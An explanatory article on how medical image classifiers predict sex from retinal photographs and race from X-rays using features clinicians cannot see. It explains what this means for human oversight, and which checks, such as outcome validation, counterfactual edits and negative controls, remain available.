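# Overseeing AI Models That Rely on Features Humans Cannot Perceive

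## How a model can use image features that experts cannot see

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label or a score, such as the probability that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. Hospitals use classifiers to help read scans, and researchers have found that some predict correctly from patterns that trained people do not perceive. For example, classifiers can predict a patient's race from an X-ray, and they can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye specialists cannot do.

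An imperceptible feature is a pattern in the input that helps the model predict but that trained people do not perceive when they look at the same input. Such features cause problems for the overseer, the person or institution that must decide whether anyone may rely on the model's output. The overseer could be a radiologist reading a single scan, a hospital choosing software, or a regulator.

### How a classifier learns from labelled pictures

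A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers. In an ordinary grey picture, each number gives the brightness of one pixel, from 0 (black) to 255 (white). *Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018) describes the design that came to dominate the reading of medical images. A small grid of adjustable numbers, typically three by three, slides across the picture. At each position, the computer multiplies these numbers by the pixels beneath them and adds up the results. One such grid gives high values at horizontal edges, and another gives high values at vertical edges. Later layers repeat the operation on the results of earlier layers, so they respond to more complicated patterns. The last layers turn these results into a score for each possible label.

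Nobody chooses the numbers in those grids by hand. They usually start out random, and training sets them. The computer runs a batch of labelled pictures through the network and compares the scores with the labels. *Deep blueprint*, a guide to image classification for ecologists, gives the example of a network that puts 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on three classes when the first is correct, so that the ideal scores would have been 1, 0 and 0. A formula known as the loss turns that gap into a single number, L. For each adjustable number w in the network, the computer then works out how L would change if w rose slightly, and moves w a small step in the direction that lowers L:

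w := w − α · ∂L/∂w

Here α sets the step size. After many such steps, the scores fit the training labels well, and the developers test the network on pictures they held back from training.

Nothing in this procedure refers to what a person could see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. If the label y is either +1 or −1, and f averages zero over all pictures, the feature is useful when the average of y · f(x) is above zero, which means that f is higher on average for pictures labeled +1 than for those labeled −1. Training exploits any feature that is useful in this sense, so a tail or a pair of ears has no advantage over an equally predictive pattern that looks like noise to a person. Ilyas and colleagues also trained working classifiers on photographs whose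 labels looked plainly wrong to people.

A network's design makes it more likely to learn some patterns than others. For example, a grid that slides over the whole picture is better suited to patterns that can appear anywhere than to patterns tied to one corner. But this bias does not depend on whether people can see the patterns, and Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) note in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that nothing requires a standard network's intermediate steps to be interpretable to people.

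### Measuring how well it predicts

Developers most often report a classifier's performance as an AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a model gives scores of 0.8 and 0.4 to two patients with cancer, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three patients without it. There are six ways to pair a patient with cancer and a patient without it. The patient with cancer has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

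Someone must choose a threshold to decide which patients to call back, a decision the AUC does not involve. If the hospital flags everyone above 0.7, it catches one of the two cancers and raises no false alarms. If it flags everyone above 0.35, it catches both cancers but also flags one healthy patient. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, which is 50% at the first threshold and 100% at the second. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, which falls from 100% to 67%.

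A patient who has just tested positive will want to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. It falls as the condition becomes rarer. Suppose 1,000 people take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If 100 of them are ill, the test flags 90 ill people and 90 healthy people, so half of the flags are correct. If only 10 are ill, it flags 9 ill people and 99 healthy people, so about one flag in twelve is correct. The AUC can be the same in both groups. It also stays the same when a model's scores are all too high, which is one reason *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends publishing it with a plot of predicted against actual risk and a measure of clinical benefit.

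All these figures depend on where the test pictures came from. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify them by position. They also describe a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from others. The network had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

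Position and token are both shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the available data for reasons unrelated to what the model is meant to detect. Held-out images from the same hospitals carry the same tokens, so an ordinary test does not reveal the problem. External validation, which means testing the model on data from places or equipment not used in building it, is more likely to reveal it.

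The token was in plain view, though. People can often see a shortcut, and a feature they cannot perceive can be a real sign of disease. An overseer needs to know whether a pattern is related to the disease, which cannot be determined from whether people can see it.

### Why experts miss a feature

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper on such features, suggests two possible reasons why people fail to recognise them: human eyesight may be too coarse, or people may be unable to take in a pattern spread over the whole image. Medical imaging has examples of both, as well as patterns that people can see but nobody has learned to look for.

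Some patterns in a CT scan are too faint for a radiologist to see. According to *Pixel-Level Deep Segmentation*, a CT image holds 4,096 levels of grey, but the displays radiologists use show at most 256. Estimates of how many levels the eye can distinguish vary widely. The same paper gives a figure of perhaps 700 to 900, *Quick guide on radiology image pre-processing for deep learning applications* gives about 100 at one time, and *Seeing or believing in hyperplexed spatial proteomics via antibodies* cites one published estimate of about 30. Even the highest of these is far below 4,096. Radiologists work around the limit by spreading the screen's greys across a chosen range of densities, which turns everything above that range white and everything below it black.

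Zhou and Tian (2025), in *Human visual perception‐based grayscale contrast enhancement with adaptive window settings*, measured how much the display setting affects what people can see in a CT scan. They scanned a test object containing a rod 10 millimetres wide that differed from its surroundings by 3 Hounsfield units, the density scale of CT, on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. The standard display setting spreads its 256 greys over 300 units, so the rod differed from its surroundings by about two and a half grey levels. The formula they use for human vision puts the smallest noticeable difference at 3 levels against a mid-grey, and higher against darker or lighter greys. Four physicists looked for the rod in 720 images, half of which contained it. With the standard setting, they found it in 33%, 46%, 70% and 86% of the images that contained it. With a display adjusted for each image,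 they found it in 78–96%. The underlying scan was the same in both cases, and a classifier that works directly on the scan's numbers is unaffected by the display setting.

Mammograms provide an example of a pattern spread across the image. In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018), 23 breast-imaging doctors viewed each of 200 mammograms for half a second and scored how abnormal it was. Forty of the images came from women who later developed breast cancer but whose mammogram at the time contained no visible sign of it, even in hindsight. The median doctor separated these from 40 normal mammograms with an AUC of about 0.555, and the best doctor reached 0.674. This is far too weak to guide a decision about any one woman, but 20 of the 23 doctors did better than chance, so the images held some information about later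 cancer.

In an earlier experiment that Brennan and colleagues describe, radiologists could tell abnormal mammograms from normal ones after a brief look, but did no better than chance at marking the abnormal spot. Longer viewing seems to make little difference. The experiment in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk* removed the time limit and found no dramatic change in the experts' performance, while people without radiological training performed at chance with or without the limit.

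The third reason is the best documented, because in one case researchers traced a feature from a model's output to a pattern that people could identify in tissue. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict from slides of tumour tissue which patients would die of their cancer within five years. Its AUC was about 0.70. Features that pathologists already record, such as tumour stage and grade, explained only 18% of the variation in its scores. The team then used a second model to sort small patches of tissue into 200 groups by visual similarity, and these groups together explained 73–80% of the variation. The group most strongly linked to high risk scores showed small clumps of tumour cells next to fat. Five people, two of them pathologists, then judged whether each of 200 patches showed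 this pattern, and they were right 87.0–95.5% of the time.

People could learn to see this pattern of contact between tumour and fat, and *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) tested whether their scores predicted survival. Two pathologists studied examples and then scored slides from 258 patients at a hospital in Monza, Italy, without knowing the patients' outcomes. At any given time, patients with widespread tumour-fat contact were dying at 1.87 times the rate of patients with none, after adjustment for tumour stage (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 2.85). Smaller amounts of contact made no measurable difference to the death rate.

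Pathologists in Augsburg had meanwhile described much the same pattern by eye. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, compared the two and found that 66.9% of the patches from the original study also met the Augsburg definition, which requires tumour cells to touch fat directly. Among tumours without direct contact, the machine-derived pattern had no significant link to survival. The human definition may therefore be more precise.

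The reason experts cannot see a feature affects what can be done about it. A better display may make a faint pattern visible, and training can help experts notice one they have overlooked. A pattern spread over the whole image has no single spot to enlarge or circle. An overseer with an unexplained prediction usually does not know which of these cases applies, or whether the model has found a shortcut.

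### What ordinary oversight assumes

Most oversight of medical AI relies on a person visually checking the software's output. When the software marks a suspected fracture, the radiologist examines that part of the bone and agrees or disagrees. The European Union's AI Act similarly relies on human judgement. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises Article 14 as saying that the people who oversee a high-risk system should be able to interpret its outputs correctly, stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much, and decide when not to use it.

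Human review of a model's output usually assumes that a reviewer with the same input can tell whether the output is justified. This assumption fails when the model uses a feature the reviewer cannot perceive. If a model flags a scan and the radiologist finds nothing there, the model could be wrong, or it could be right because of something the radiologist cannot see. A second look at the scan would normally distinguish these cases, but here it does almost nothing to help.

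Developers often try to help reviewers with a saliency map, a heat map of the image regions that most influenced the model's output. At best, the map shows a location. If the reviewer sees nothing unusual there, or if the map highlights half the image, the reviewer still doesn't know what feature the model used.

### What an overseer can still check

The most direct substitute is an outcome check, which compares the prediction with what later turns out to be true and doesn't require knowing how the model reached it. Survival records in Monza provided this check for the tumour-fat pattern. Outcome checks are slow (the deaths in that study came on average about five years into follow-up), and they are limited by the data they use. The pneumonia detector, for example, would have passed one at the hospitals where it was trained.

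When waiting is unacceptable, a second kind of measurement, such as an MRI scan after a mammogram, may confirm or refute the prediction sooner. It has to be able to detect the condition at the stage when the model flags it, and for some predictions no such measurement exists.

Another approach is to alter the input and see how the output changes. Geirhos and colleagues retell a colleague's story about laboratory rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability vanished once the experimenters controlled for smell. Researchers can test classifiers the same way by blurring an image, cropping it or covering part of it. These tests can also show whether a model uses an attribute, such as the patient's age, or merely encodes it. A model encodes an attribute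 if someone can read it from the model's internal values, but uses it only if it changes the model's outputs. The method depends on somebody thinking of the right alteration. For example, varying the size of the stars and moons would have exposed a network that counted white pixels, but not one that relied on position.

In a negative control, researchers change the label instead, training the model to predict something that the input should not reveal. If the model succeeds, a shortcut is probably present.

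Based on the evidence from these checks, an overseer can validate the model, restrict it or accept it. Validating it means showing that its output is reliable for a stated use, which requires enough cases with known answers from the places where the model will run. Restricting it means limiting it to the patients, equipment or decisions that the evidence covers, or removing the feature from its input. This requires knowing where the evidence stops and being able to enforce the limit. Accepting it means relying on its output without an explanation of its basis, which requires someone to take responsibility for errors that no reviewer will catch by looking at the images.

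## Sex predicted from photographs of the retina

A fundus camera photographs the back of the eye through the pupil. The picture shows the retina, the eye's light-sensitive layer, and the blood vessels that branch across it from the optic disc, a pale circle where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The macula, beside the disc, provides detailed central vision, and the small pit at its centre is the fovea. Some clinics use authorised software to detect diabetic eye disease in these photographs. Ophthalmologists check all of these structures for disease, but they cannot tell a patient's sex from the photographs.

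Predicting sex has no clinical value, because the patient's record already states their sex. But it is a good test case, because an overseer can immediately check almost every prediction against the record.

### The first results

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017; journal version 2018), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks at Google on photographs from 284,335 patients. Most were patients of EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. The rest had volunteered for UK Biobank, a British health study. The team tested the networks on 12,026 other UK Biobank participants and 999 other EyePACS patients. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 in both groups.

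The network's age estimates for UK Biobank participants were off by 3.26 years on average, compared with 7.06 years for guessing the average age every time. It predicted systolic blood pressure and smoking less well. Its average error for blood pressure was 11.35 mmHg, compared with 14.57 for guessing the average. The predictions stopped rising once actual pressure passed about 150 mmHg, so they understated the highest pressures. The AUC for smoking was 0.71.

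To find out where in the picture the information was, the team made saliency maps and showed them to ophthalmologists who did not know which prediction each map belonged to. The maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc. However, the team made the maps with separate, smaller networks, trained only for this purpose, that predicted less well, so they are weak evidence about the network that scored 0.97.

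Both test groups came from the programmes that had supplied the training photographs, so neither test was external validation in the strict sense. But a shortcut would have had to work in both groups, which differed a great deal. UK Biobank photographed mostly healthy white volunteers with one camera model, while EyePACS clinics photographed mostly Hispanic patients with diabetes, using several camera models.

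### Replication

*Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020), a letter to an ophthalmology journal, reported that nobody had yet replicated the result. Poplin's team had not shared its network or explained it in detail. Ophthalmologists had proposed many explanations for the network's success, most of them anatomical, such as the geometry of the vessels. One whimsical suggestion was that the network had detected traces of mascara, which would have been a shortcut.

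Dieck and colleagues then trained their own network on 70% of the UK Biobank photographs and published it online. It classified 82.9% of the test photographs correctly, which they considered a successful reproduction. They also used it to test one proposed explanation. Each cell in a typical woman's body switches off one of its two X chromosomes at random, which might leave a patchwork pattern among the retina's light-sensitive cells. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so they cannot have the patchwork. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with the syndrome as female, so the team rejected the explanation.

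Betzler, Yang and colleagues (2021) reported a stronger replication from Singapore in *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*. Their network, trained on photographs of Malay, Chinese and Indian adults, reached an AUC of 0.94 per person. It did somewhat worse for people over 65 (0.90) than for younger adults (0.96). Networks can also predict sex from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to scan the layers of the retina in depth. The review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes a study by Munk and colleagues in which the AUC was 0.80 from fundus photographs and 0.90 from OCT volumes. Because the prediction works in several populations and with a second instrument, most of the signal very likely lies in the eye and not in the camera or the clinic.

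### Lower accuracy in diseased eyes

A model can use a real signal and still misclassify some patients. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) used a Google service that lets doctors train a network without writing code. They gave it 173,819 photographs from 84,743 UK Biobank participants. (The paper's abstract gives 84,743 as the number of photographs, but its table gives it as the number of patients.) On later UK Biobank photographs, the network had an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%. In external validation on photographs from 252 patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, its accuracy fell to 78.6%.

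Disease at the fovea accounted for nearly all of the drop in accuracy. The network was 85.4% accurate among the 144 Moorfields patients without foveal disease, almost as accurate as in UK Biobank, but only 69.4% accurate among the 108 patients with it. The hospital used a different camera model from UK Biobank, but the result in patients without foveal disease suggests that this made little difference.

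An overseer should therefore not expect 78.6% accuracy at another hospital. If the two subgroup figures held elsewhere, the network would be right about 84% of the time in a clinic where one patient in ten had foveal disease, and about 73% of the time where eight in ten did. Ophthalmologists can see foveal disease in the photographs, even though they cannot see whatever reveals the patient's sex. A hospital could restrict the network to eyes without foveal disease and have staff check the photographs to enforce the limit.

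Korot and colleagues took the drop as a sign that the fovea matters for the prediction. But their network had learned from a mostly healthy population, so unfamiliar damage might have disrupted its output even if the fovea contained no information about sex. Betzler and colleagues found more evidence for the optic disc. When they tested their network on 649 photographs that did not include the disc, its AUC was only 0.69. These photographs were also unusual because they showed the edge of the retina. The team concluded that both the disc and the fovea probably contribute.

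Korot and colleagues also tested the network on 714 UK Biobank photographs that their quality check had rejected because the macula, disc or vessels were not clear enough. It still classified 77.0% correctly. A specialist's judgement that a photograph is unreadable is therefore a poor guide to whether a network can extract information from it. Part of the signal may also lie outside the anatomy that specialists look for.

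### From a network's pictures to five measured differences

In 2023, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues set out to identify specific differences between male and female retinas that people could learn to see (*Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*). They first trained a network on part of a set of 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes, having excluded diseased eyes so that the network could not rely on diseases more common in one sex. Its AUC was 0.658 on test photographs from a public collection and 0.728 on photographs from Vancouver General Hospital. As a negative control, they trained the same design on randomly shuffled labels, and it did no better than chance.

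Next, they looked for patterns in saliency maps, which highlighted the optic disc, the vessels and sometimes the fovea, and in photographs altered step by step to make the network's output more strongly male or female. The "male" versions gained thick, tube-like structures resembling vessels, and their optic discs became sharper. The team turned these impressions into 14 hypotheses that they could test by measurement, such as that men's vessels have more branches and that the area around the disc is darker in men.

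They then measured these properties in 100 new photographs and reported significant differences between the sexes for nine of the 14. After measuring the nine again in another 400 photographs and correcting for multiple comparisons, they confirmed five. The table gives the effect size for each, which is the difference between the male and female averages divided by the typical variation between individuals.

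| Difference found in men's eyes | Effect size in 100 photographs | Effect size in 400 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| More branching points in the vessels | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| Darker area around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| More vessel coverage in the upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 |

The table also shows why the team needed separate sets of photographs. All five differences shrank in the larger set, most of them by more than half. Others vanished, such as the difference in the share of the whole picture covered by vessels, which had an effect size of 0.59 in the first 100 photographs and 0.01 in the next 400. With 14 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is about an even chance that at least one will pass by chance alone, and the differences that pass in a small sample tend to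 be exaggerated by chance. If the team had reused the training photographs, hypotheses drawn from the network's visualisations might also have described accidental patterns, which a network can learn from the photographs it is trained on.

The paper's table for the first 100 photographs lists ten differences with a p-value below 0.05, not nine. The tenth, vessel coverage of the macula, is missing from the retest results. This matters because other work suggests that the macula helps networks predict sex. In 2021, Ilanchezian and colleagues used a BagNet, a network that scores small patches of a picture separately and adds up the results, so that anyone can see how much each patch contributed. According to Delavari and colleagues, the optic disc provided most of the evidence for "male" and the macula most of the evidence for "female". The BagNet study did not identify what differed in those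 areas.

### Teaching people to see the difference

Delavari and colleagues then tried to teach people the new features, much as another team taught chess grandmasters ideas from the game-playing program AlphaZero. They recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Each participant saw 100 pairs of photographs, each showing one man's eye and one woman's, and picked the man's. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, neither significantly different from chance.

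In about 15 minutes of training, participants watched a short presentation on the differences and then practised on 50 pairs, seeing the correct answer after each choice. On a further 100 pairs without feedback, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the non-experts 66.2%, so years of reading retinal photographs gave no advantage. The researchers compare this with sexing day-old chicks, a skill that seemed to require long experience until somebody described the distinguishing feature to beginners.

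An earlier attempt worked much less well. Dieck and colleagues covered parts of photographs with grey squares to see which areas their network depended on, which drew their attention to the angle between two veins near the optic disc. They built an online quiz that explained this angle and other visible features, gave people 50 practice photographs with feedback, and then tested them on 50 more. The 210 participants averaged 54% correct. They judged single photographs, which is harder than choosing between two, but this explains only part of the difference. By a standard calculation, someone who is right on 66% of pairs would be right on about 61% of single photographs.

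When participants choose from pairs, their share of correct choices measures the same thing as an AUC, so their scores can be compared with those of the networks. By this measure, trained people matched Delavari's network on the public photographs (66%) and did worse than it on the Vancouver ones (73%).

People can also measure features with software instead of judging them by eye. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2020), which prompted Dieck's letter, started from anatomy that eye doctors already knew about. The team measured the colour around the optic disc, the shape of the disc and the paths of the main vessels in 112 healthy young adults. Men's retinas were redder, probably because the layer behind the retina is thinner in men and its large blood vessels show through. A formula combining seven measurements predicted sex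 with an AUC of 0.779, which the paper mislabels as an accuracy of 77.9%.

The same group later used 42 measurements to predict the sex of 1,653 people aged 40 or over on the Japanese island of Kumejima. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) gives the score as 80.4%.

| Who or what made the choice | Male–female pairs in the right order |
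|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists before training (Delavari and colleagues) | 52% |
| Ophthalmologists after training (Delavari and colleagues) | 66% |
| Network trained on a few thousand photographs (Delavari and colleagues) | 66% and 73% |
| Hand-measured features, young adults (Yamashita and colleagues) | 78% |
| Hand-measured features, age 40 and over (Yamashita and colleagues) | 80% |
| Network trained on 173,819 photographs (Korot and colleagues) | 93% |
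| Network trained on about 1.8 million photographs (Poplin and colleagues) | 97% |

Each row comes from different people and photographs, so small differences between rows mean little, but the gap between 80% and 97% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

### What the remaining gap means

According to Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute, Ipek Oruç, who led the teaching study, takes the participants' imperfect scores as a sign that more differences remain to be found. That is plausible, but the missing information may be spread across many weak differences rather than concentrated in a few striking ones. A difference with an effect size of 0.25, typical of those confirmed, would let someone choose correctly in about 57% of pairs. Around 110 independent differences of that size, perfectly combined, would raise that to 97%. A network can add up that many weak signals, but a person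 looking at a photograph cannot. If such signals make up most of the gap, ophthalmologists would be unable to match the network by eye even if researchers identified every one.

It is also uncertain whether the taught features are the ones the network uses. Delavari and colleagues note that their participants performed about as well as the network. This fits the idea that people had learned everything the network had, but they could also have reached similar scores using different evidence. The retest established that men's and women's eyes differ in five ways, but not that any of these differences affects the network's output, and the team did not alter them in photographs to find out.

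The effect sizes give some reason for doubt. Even if the five differences were independent, a viewer who combined them perfectly would choose correctly only about 65% of the time. The real limit is probably lower, since three of the five are closely related measures of the same vessels. The network scored 73% on the Vancouver photographs, so it was probably using something else as well. The participants, who scored 66%, may have done the same. All of them practised with feedback, and no comparison group practised without hearing about the features, so the experiment cannot show how much they learned from the presentation and how much from practice.

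In their quiz data, Dieck and colleagues found no significant correlation between how confidently people and the network classified the same photographs. If both had relied mainly on the same features, the same photographs should have been easy for both.

The taught features are therefore of limited use to an overseer. An ophthalmologist who knows them can sometimes see a reason for the network's answer, but the network may have used other features to reach it, and its answer may be correct even when it contradicts the taught ones.

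### The fundus sex index

The Kumejima study turned its formula's output into a fundus sex index, which runs from 0 for the most masculine-looking retina to 1 for the most feminine. Men averaged 0.35 and women 0.64, with wide overlap. The index comes from measurements that researchers can inspect one by one, unlike a large network's score. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, an earlier study of the same population, found that within each sex, people with more masculine retinas tended to have longer eyeballs. The size and shape of the eye may therefore explain part of the signal.

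In the 2026 study, the index was related to smoking only because it was related to sex, which illustrates how a prediction can succeed for an unexpected reason. Smokers had more masculine retinas, with an average index of 0.39 against 0.57 for non-smokers, but 69.5% of the men smoked and only 15.1% of the women. Within each sex, the index did not differ significantly between smokers and non-smokers.

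Sex alone predicts which of these islanders smoked with an AUC of 0.78, higher than the 0.71 that Poplin and colleagues reported for smoking in UK Biobank. The smoking gap between men and women may have been much smaller in UK Biobank, but their table of patient characteristics gives only one smoking rate for both sexes combined. Still, a network that can recognise sex and age can use them to predict anything related to them. To learn whether the network detects an effect of smoking on the retina, an overseer would have to test it on men and women separately, and within narrow age bands.

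Yamashita and colleagues found that women with high blood pressure or diabetes had slightly more feminine retinas than other women. This evidence is weak because only 27 women had diabetes, and only sex was significantly related to the index when the team analysed all the factors together.

### Editing one feature at a time

In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) also used saliency maps, this time for patients with diabetic eye disease. They matched men and women for age, ethnicity, severity of disease and blood sugar control, to stop the network from using those differences, and reached AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75 with two versions of the network. The maps highlighted the macula in women and the disc and outer vessels in men. The team suggested that the disease might develop differently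 in the two sexes, but noted that the maps could not identify the features involved. A simpler possibility is that the pattern has nothing to do with diabetes, since the BagNet study had already found the same division between disc and macula.

A more informative method is to generate a counterfactual image, a version of the patient's photograph changed just enough to alter the network's answer. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, did this for diabetic eye disease using a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures. They added some noise to a photograph and let the model remove it in small steps. At each step, they used a classifier to push the image towards "diseased" or "healthy", and also pushed it back towards the original photograph. Ophthalmologists and AI researchers could not tell the generated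 fundus photographs from real ones, although they could often recognise generated OCT scans.

Such images can reveal a shortcut as well as a sign of disease. Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* applied a related technique to fundus photographs, chest X-rays and photographs of the outside of the eye. One attribute it brought out in the outer-eye photographs was make-up, which was correlated with predictions of low haemoglobin, and this makes the suggestion about mascara more plausible.

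A counterfactual image usually changes several things together, so it may not show which of them mattered. *A General Bézier Tree Encoding Counterfactual Framework for Retinal-Vessel-Mediated Disease Analysis* (2026) describes a way to change them separately. The researchers converted the vessels in a photograph into adjustable curves. They varied only the vessels' twistiness, length or width, generated a new photograph each time and recorded how a classifier's output changed. For diabetic eye disease, the output changed steadily with the size of the edit. A matched control, which dropped pixels instead, had an effect at least ten times smaller. The team also tested classifiers for stroke and Alzheimer's disease, but not for sex. The method could show whether vessel length, one of Delavari's five confirmed differences, affects the output of a network that predicts sex.

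The test works only if the edit leaves the rest of the eye unchanged. *Exploring Healthy Retinal Aging with Deep Learning* describes a network that changes a person's apparent age or sex in an OCT scan and is meant to preserve their identity. In *When the Edit Changes the Patient*, Posada, Karbole and colleagues (2026) checked whether methods for editing OCT scans do preserve identity. All the methods they compared produced high-quality scans and made the requested change about equally well, but they differed markedly in how well they preserved identity. If an edit meant to change only the patient's sex also produces what is in effect another person's retina, either change could alter the output of the network being tested. A reviewer is unlikely to notice this by looking at the scans, because the details that distinguish one person's OCT scan from another's are subtle too. Posada and colleagues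 therefore recommend that researchers measure and report how well each edit preserves identity.

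## Race predicted from X-rays and CT scans

Radiologists have generally assumed that X-rays and CT scans do not show a patient's race. Race is a social category, so a network that predicts it could be detecting average physical differences between groups, the effects of different living conditions, or differences in how hospitals take the images.

Researchers began studying whether AI models can predict race from medical images because some models made more errors for certain groups. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that chest X-ray classifiers were more likely to miss disease in under-served groups, including Black patients. The classifiers received only the images, with no record of the patient's race. One possible explanation was that they could recognise race in the images and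 that this affected their output.

### Results for five types of image

Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict race directly. They used nine collections of images. The three largest hold chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from Boston (53,073 patients), CheXpert from Stanford (65,400) and a collection from Emory University in Atlanta (90,518). The others hold chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the neck and hand.

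The labels were patients' self-reported race. The team defined race as a social, political and legal construct that depends on how people identify themselves and how others see them. They did not use genetic ancestry. The chest X-ray networks distinguished Asian, Black and White patients, while the other networks distinguished only Black and White patients. The team left out Hispanic patients, because the datasets recorded them inconsistently, and groups with too few patients, such as Native Americans.

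| Type of image | AUC on held-out images from the same collection | AUC in external validation |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT (whole scan) | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 0.91–0.92 | none |
| Hand X-ray | 0.87 or 0.91 | none |
| Mammogram (all of a patient's images) | 0.81 | none |

The evidence is much stronger for chest X-rays than for the other types of image. The hand X-ray collection has only 691 images, about 140 of them used for testing, and two tables in the article give different AUCs for it. All the mammograms came from Emory, although the article's abstract presents the mammogram result as external validation.

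External validation makes it unlikely that the chest X-ray networks relied on a shortcut found at one hospital, like the metal token the pneumonia detector used. But all three collections came from American academic hospitals. If these hospitals share a difference in how they X-ray Black and White patients, a network could use that difference at all of them.

### Which explanations the team tested

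Body size affects how an X-ray looks, so the team first considered body mass index (BMI). A model that received only the BMI of CheXpert patients predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. The image networks also did well within each BMI group (AUC 0.92–0.99). BMI therefore explains very little of the networks' performance. But it combines only height and weight, so people with the same BMI could still differ in their proportions or in where they carry fat.

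On mammograms, breast density alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.54, and density and age together reached 0.61, compared with 0.81 for a model using the images. But density is a single grade for the whole breast, so finer patterns in the tissue could still differ between racial groups.

Some diseases are more common in some groups, so a network might infer race from signs of disease. Predicting race from the diagnostic labels alone gave an AUC of at most 0.61. On X-rays with no labelled finding, the image networks still reached 0.91 for Asian patients, 0.95 for Black patients and 0.94 for White patients. The labelled diseases are therefore unlikely to be the main source of the networks' accuracy, although the images could show signs of conditions that the labels don't cover. The article's summary table also gives an AUC of only 0.75 for a network trained on data with an equal distribution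 of disease, which fits this conclusion less well. The main text does not discuss this result. The training set may have been smaller, or disease may contribute more than the other tests suggest.

Earlier research had found that Black patients have higher bone density on average than White patients. To remove this information, the team capped the brightness of each X-ray at 60% of the maximum, which flattens the bright areas where bone is densest. Networks trained on the altered images still reached AUCs of 0.96 and 0.945 for Black patients. The networks therefore did not need the brightness of bone to predict race, but its outline may have survived, and the team acknowledged that it could not check how much bone remained visible.

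The team also considered whether years of unequal living conditions leave traces in the body. If so, race should be easier to predict in older patients, but the networks did about equally well in all age groups. This is evidence against an explanation based on damage that builds up over a lifetime, but not against one based on differences that arise early. A model that predicted race from age, sex, disease and body size together reached only 0.65.

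All these tests show only that the values in a patient's record contain little information about race. A network might measure a trait from the image more precisely than it was recorded.

### Filtered, degraded and cropped images

The team next altered the images to find out where the information was. A low-pass filter keeps gradual changes in brightness, such as the overall shape of the chest, and removes fine detail. A high-pass filter does the opposite. Networks trained on low-pass images predicted race well until the filter had visibly ruined the picture. Networks trained on high-pass images did well even when the radiologists on the team could not tell that the picture was an X-ray. Both overall shape and fine texture therefore carry some of the signal, but the team could not identify the pattern in either by filtering the images.

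The AUC stayed above 0.95 as the resolution fell to 160 by 160 pixels, and prediction was still better than chance at 4 by 4, where an image has only 16 brightness values.

In these experiments, the team trained a new network for each kind of altered image. The results therefore show that information about race remains in the altered images, but not whether the original network relied on it. When the team instead altered only the test images, performance fell much further, to 0.74–0.80 with added noise and 0.64–0.72 with blurring. An overseer who blurred images to hide race might succeed with an existing network, but a network trained on blurred images could still learn to predict race.

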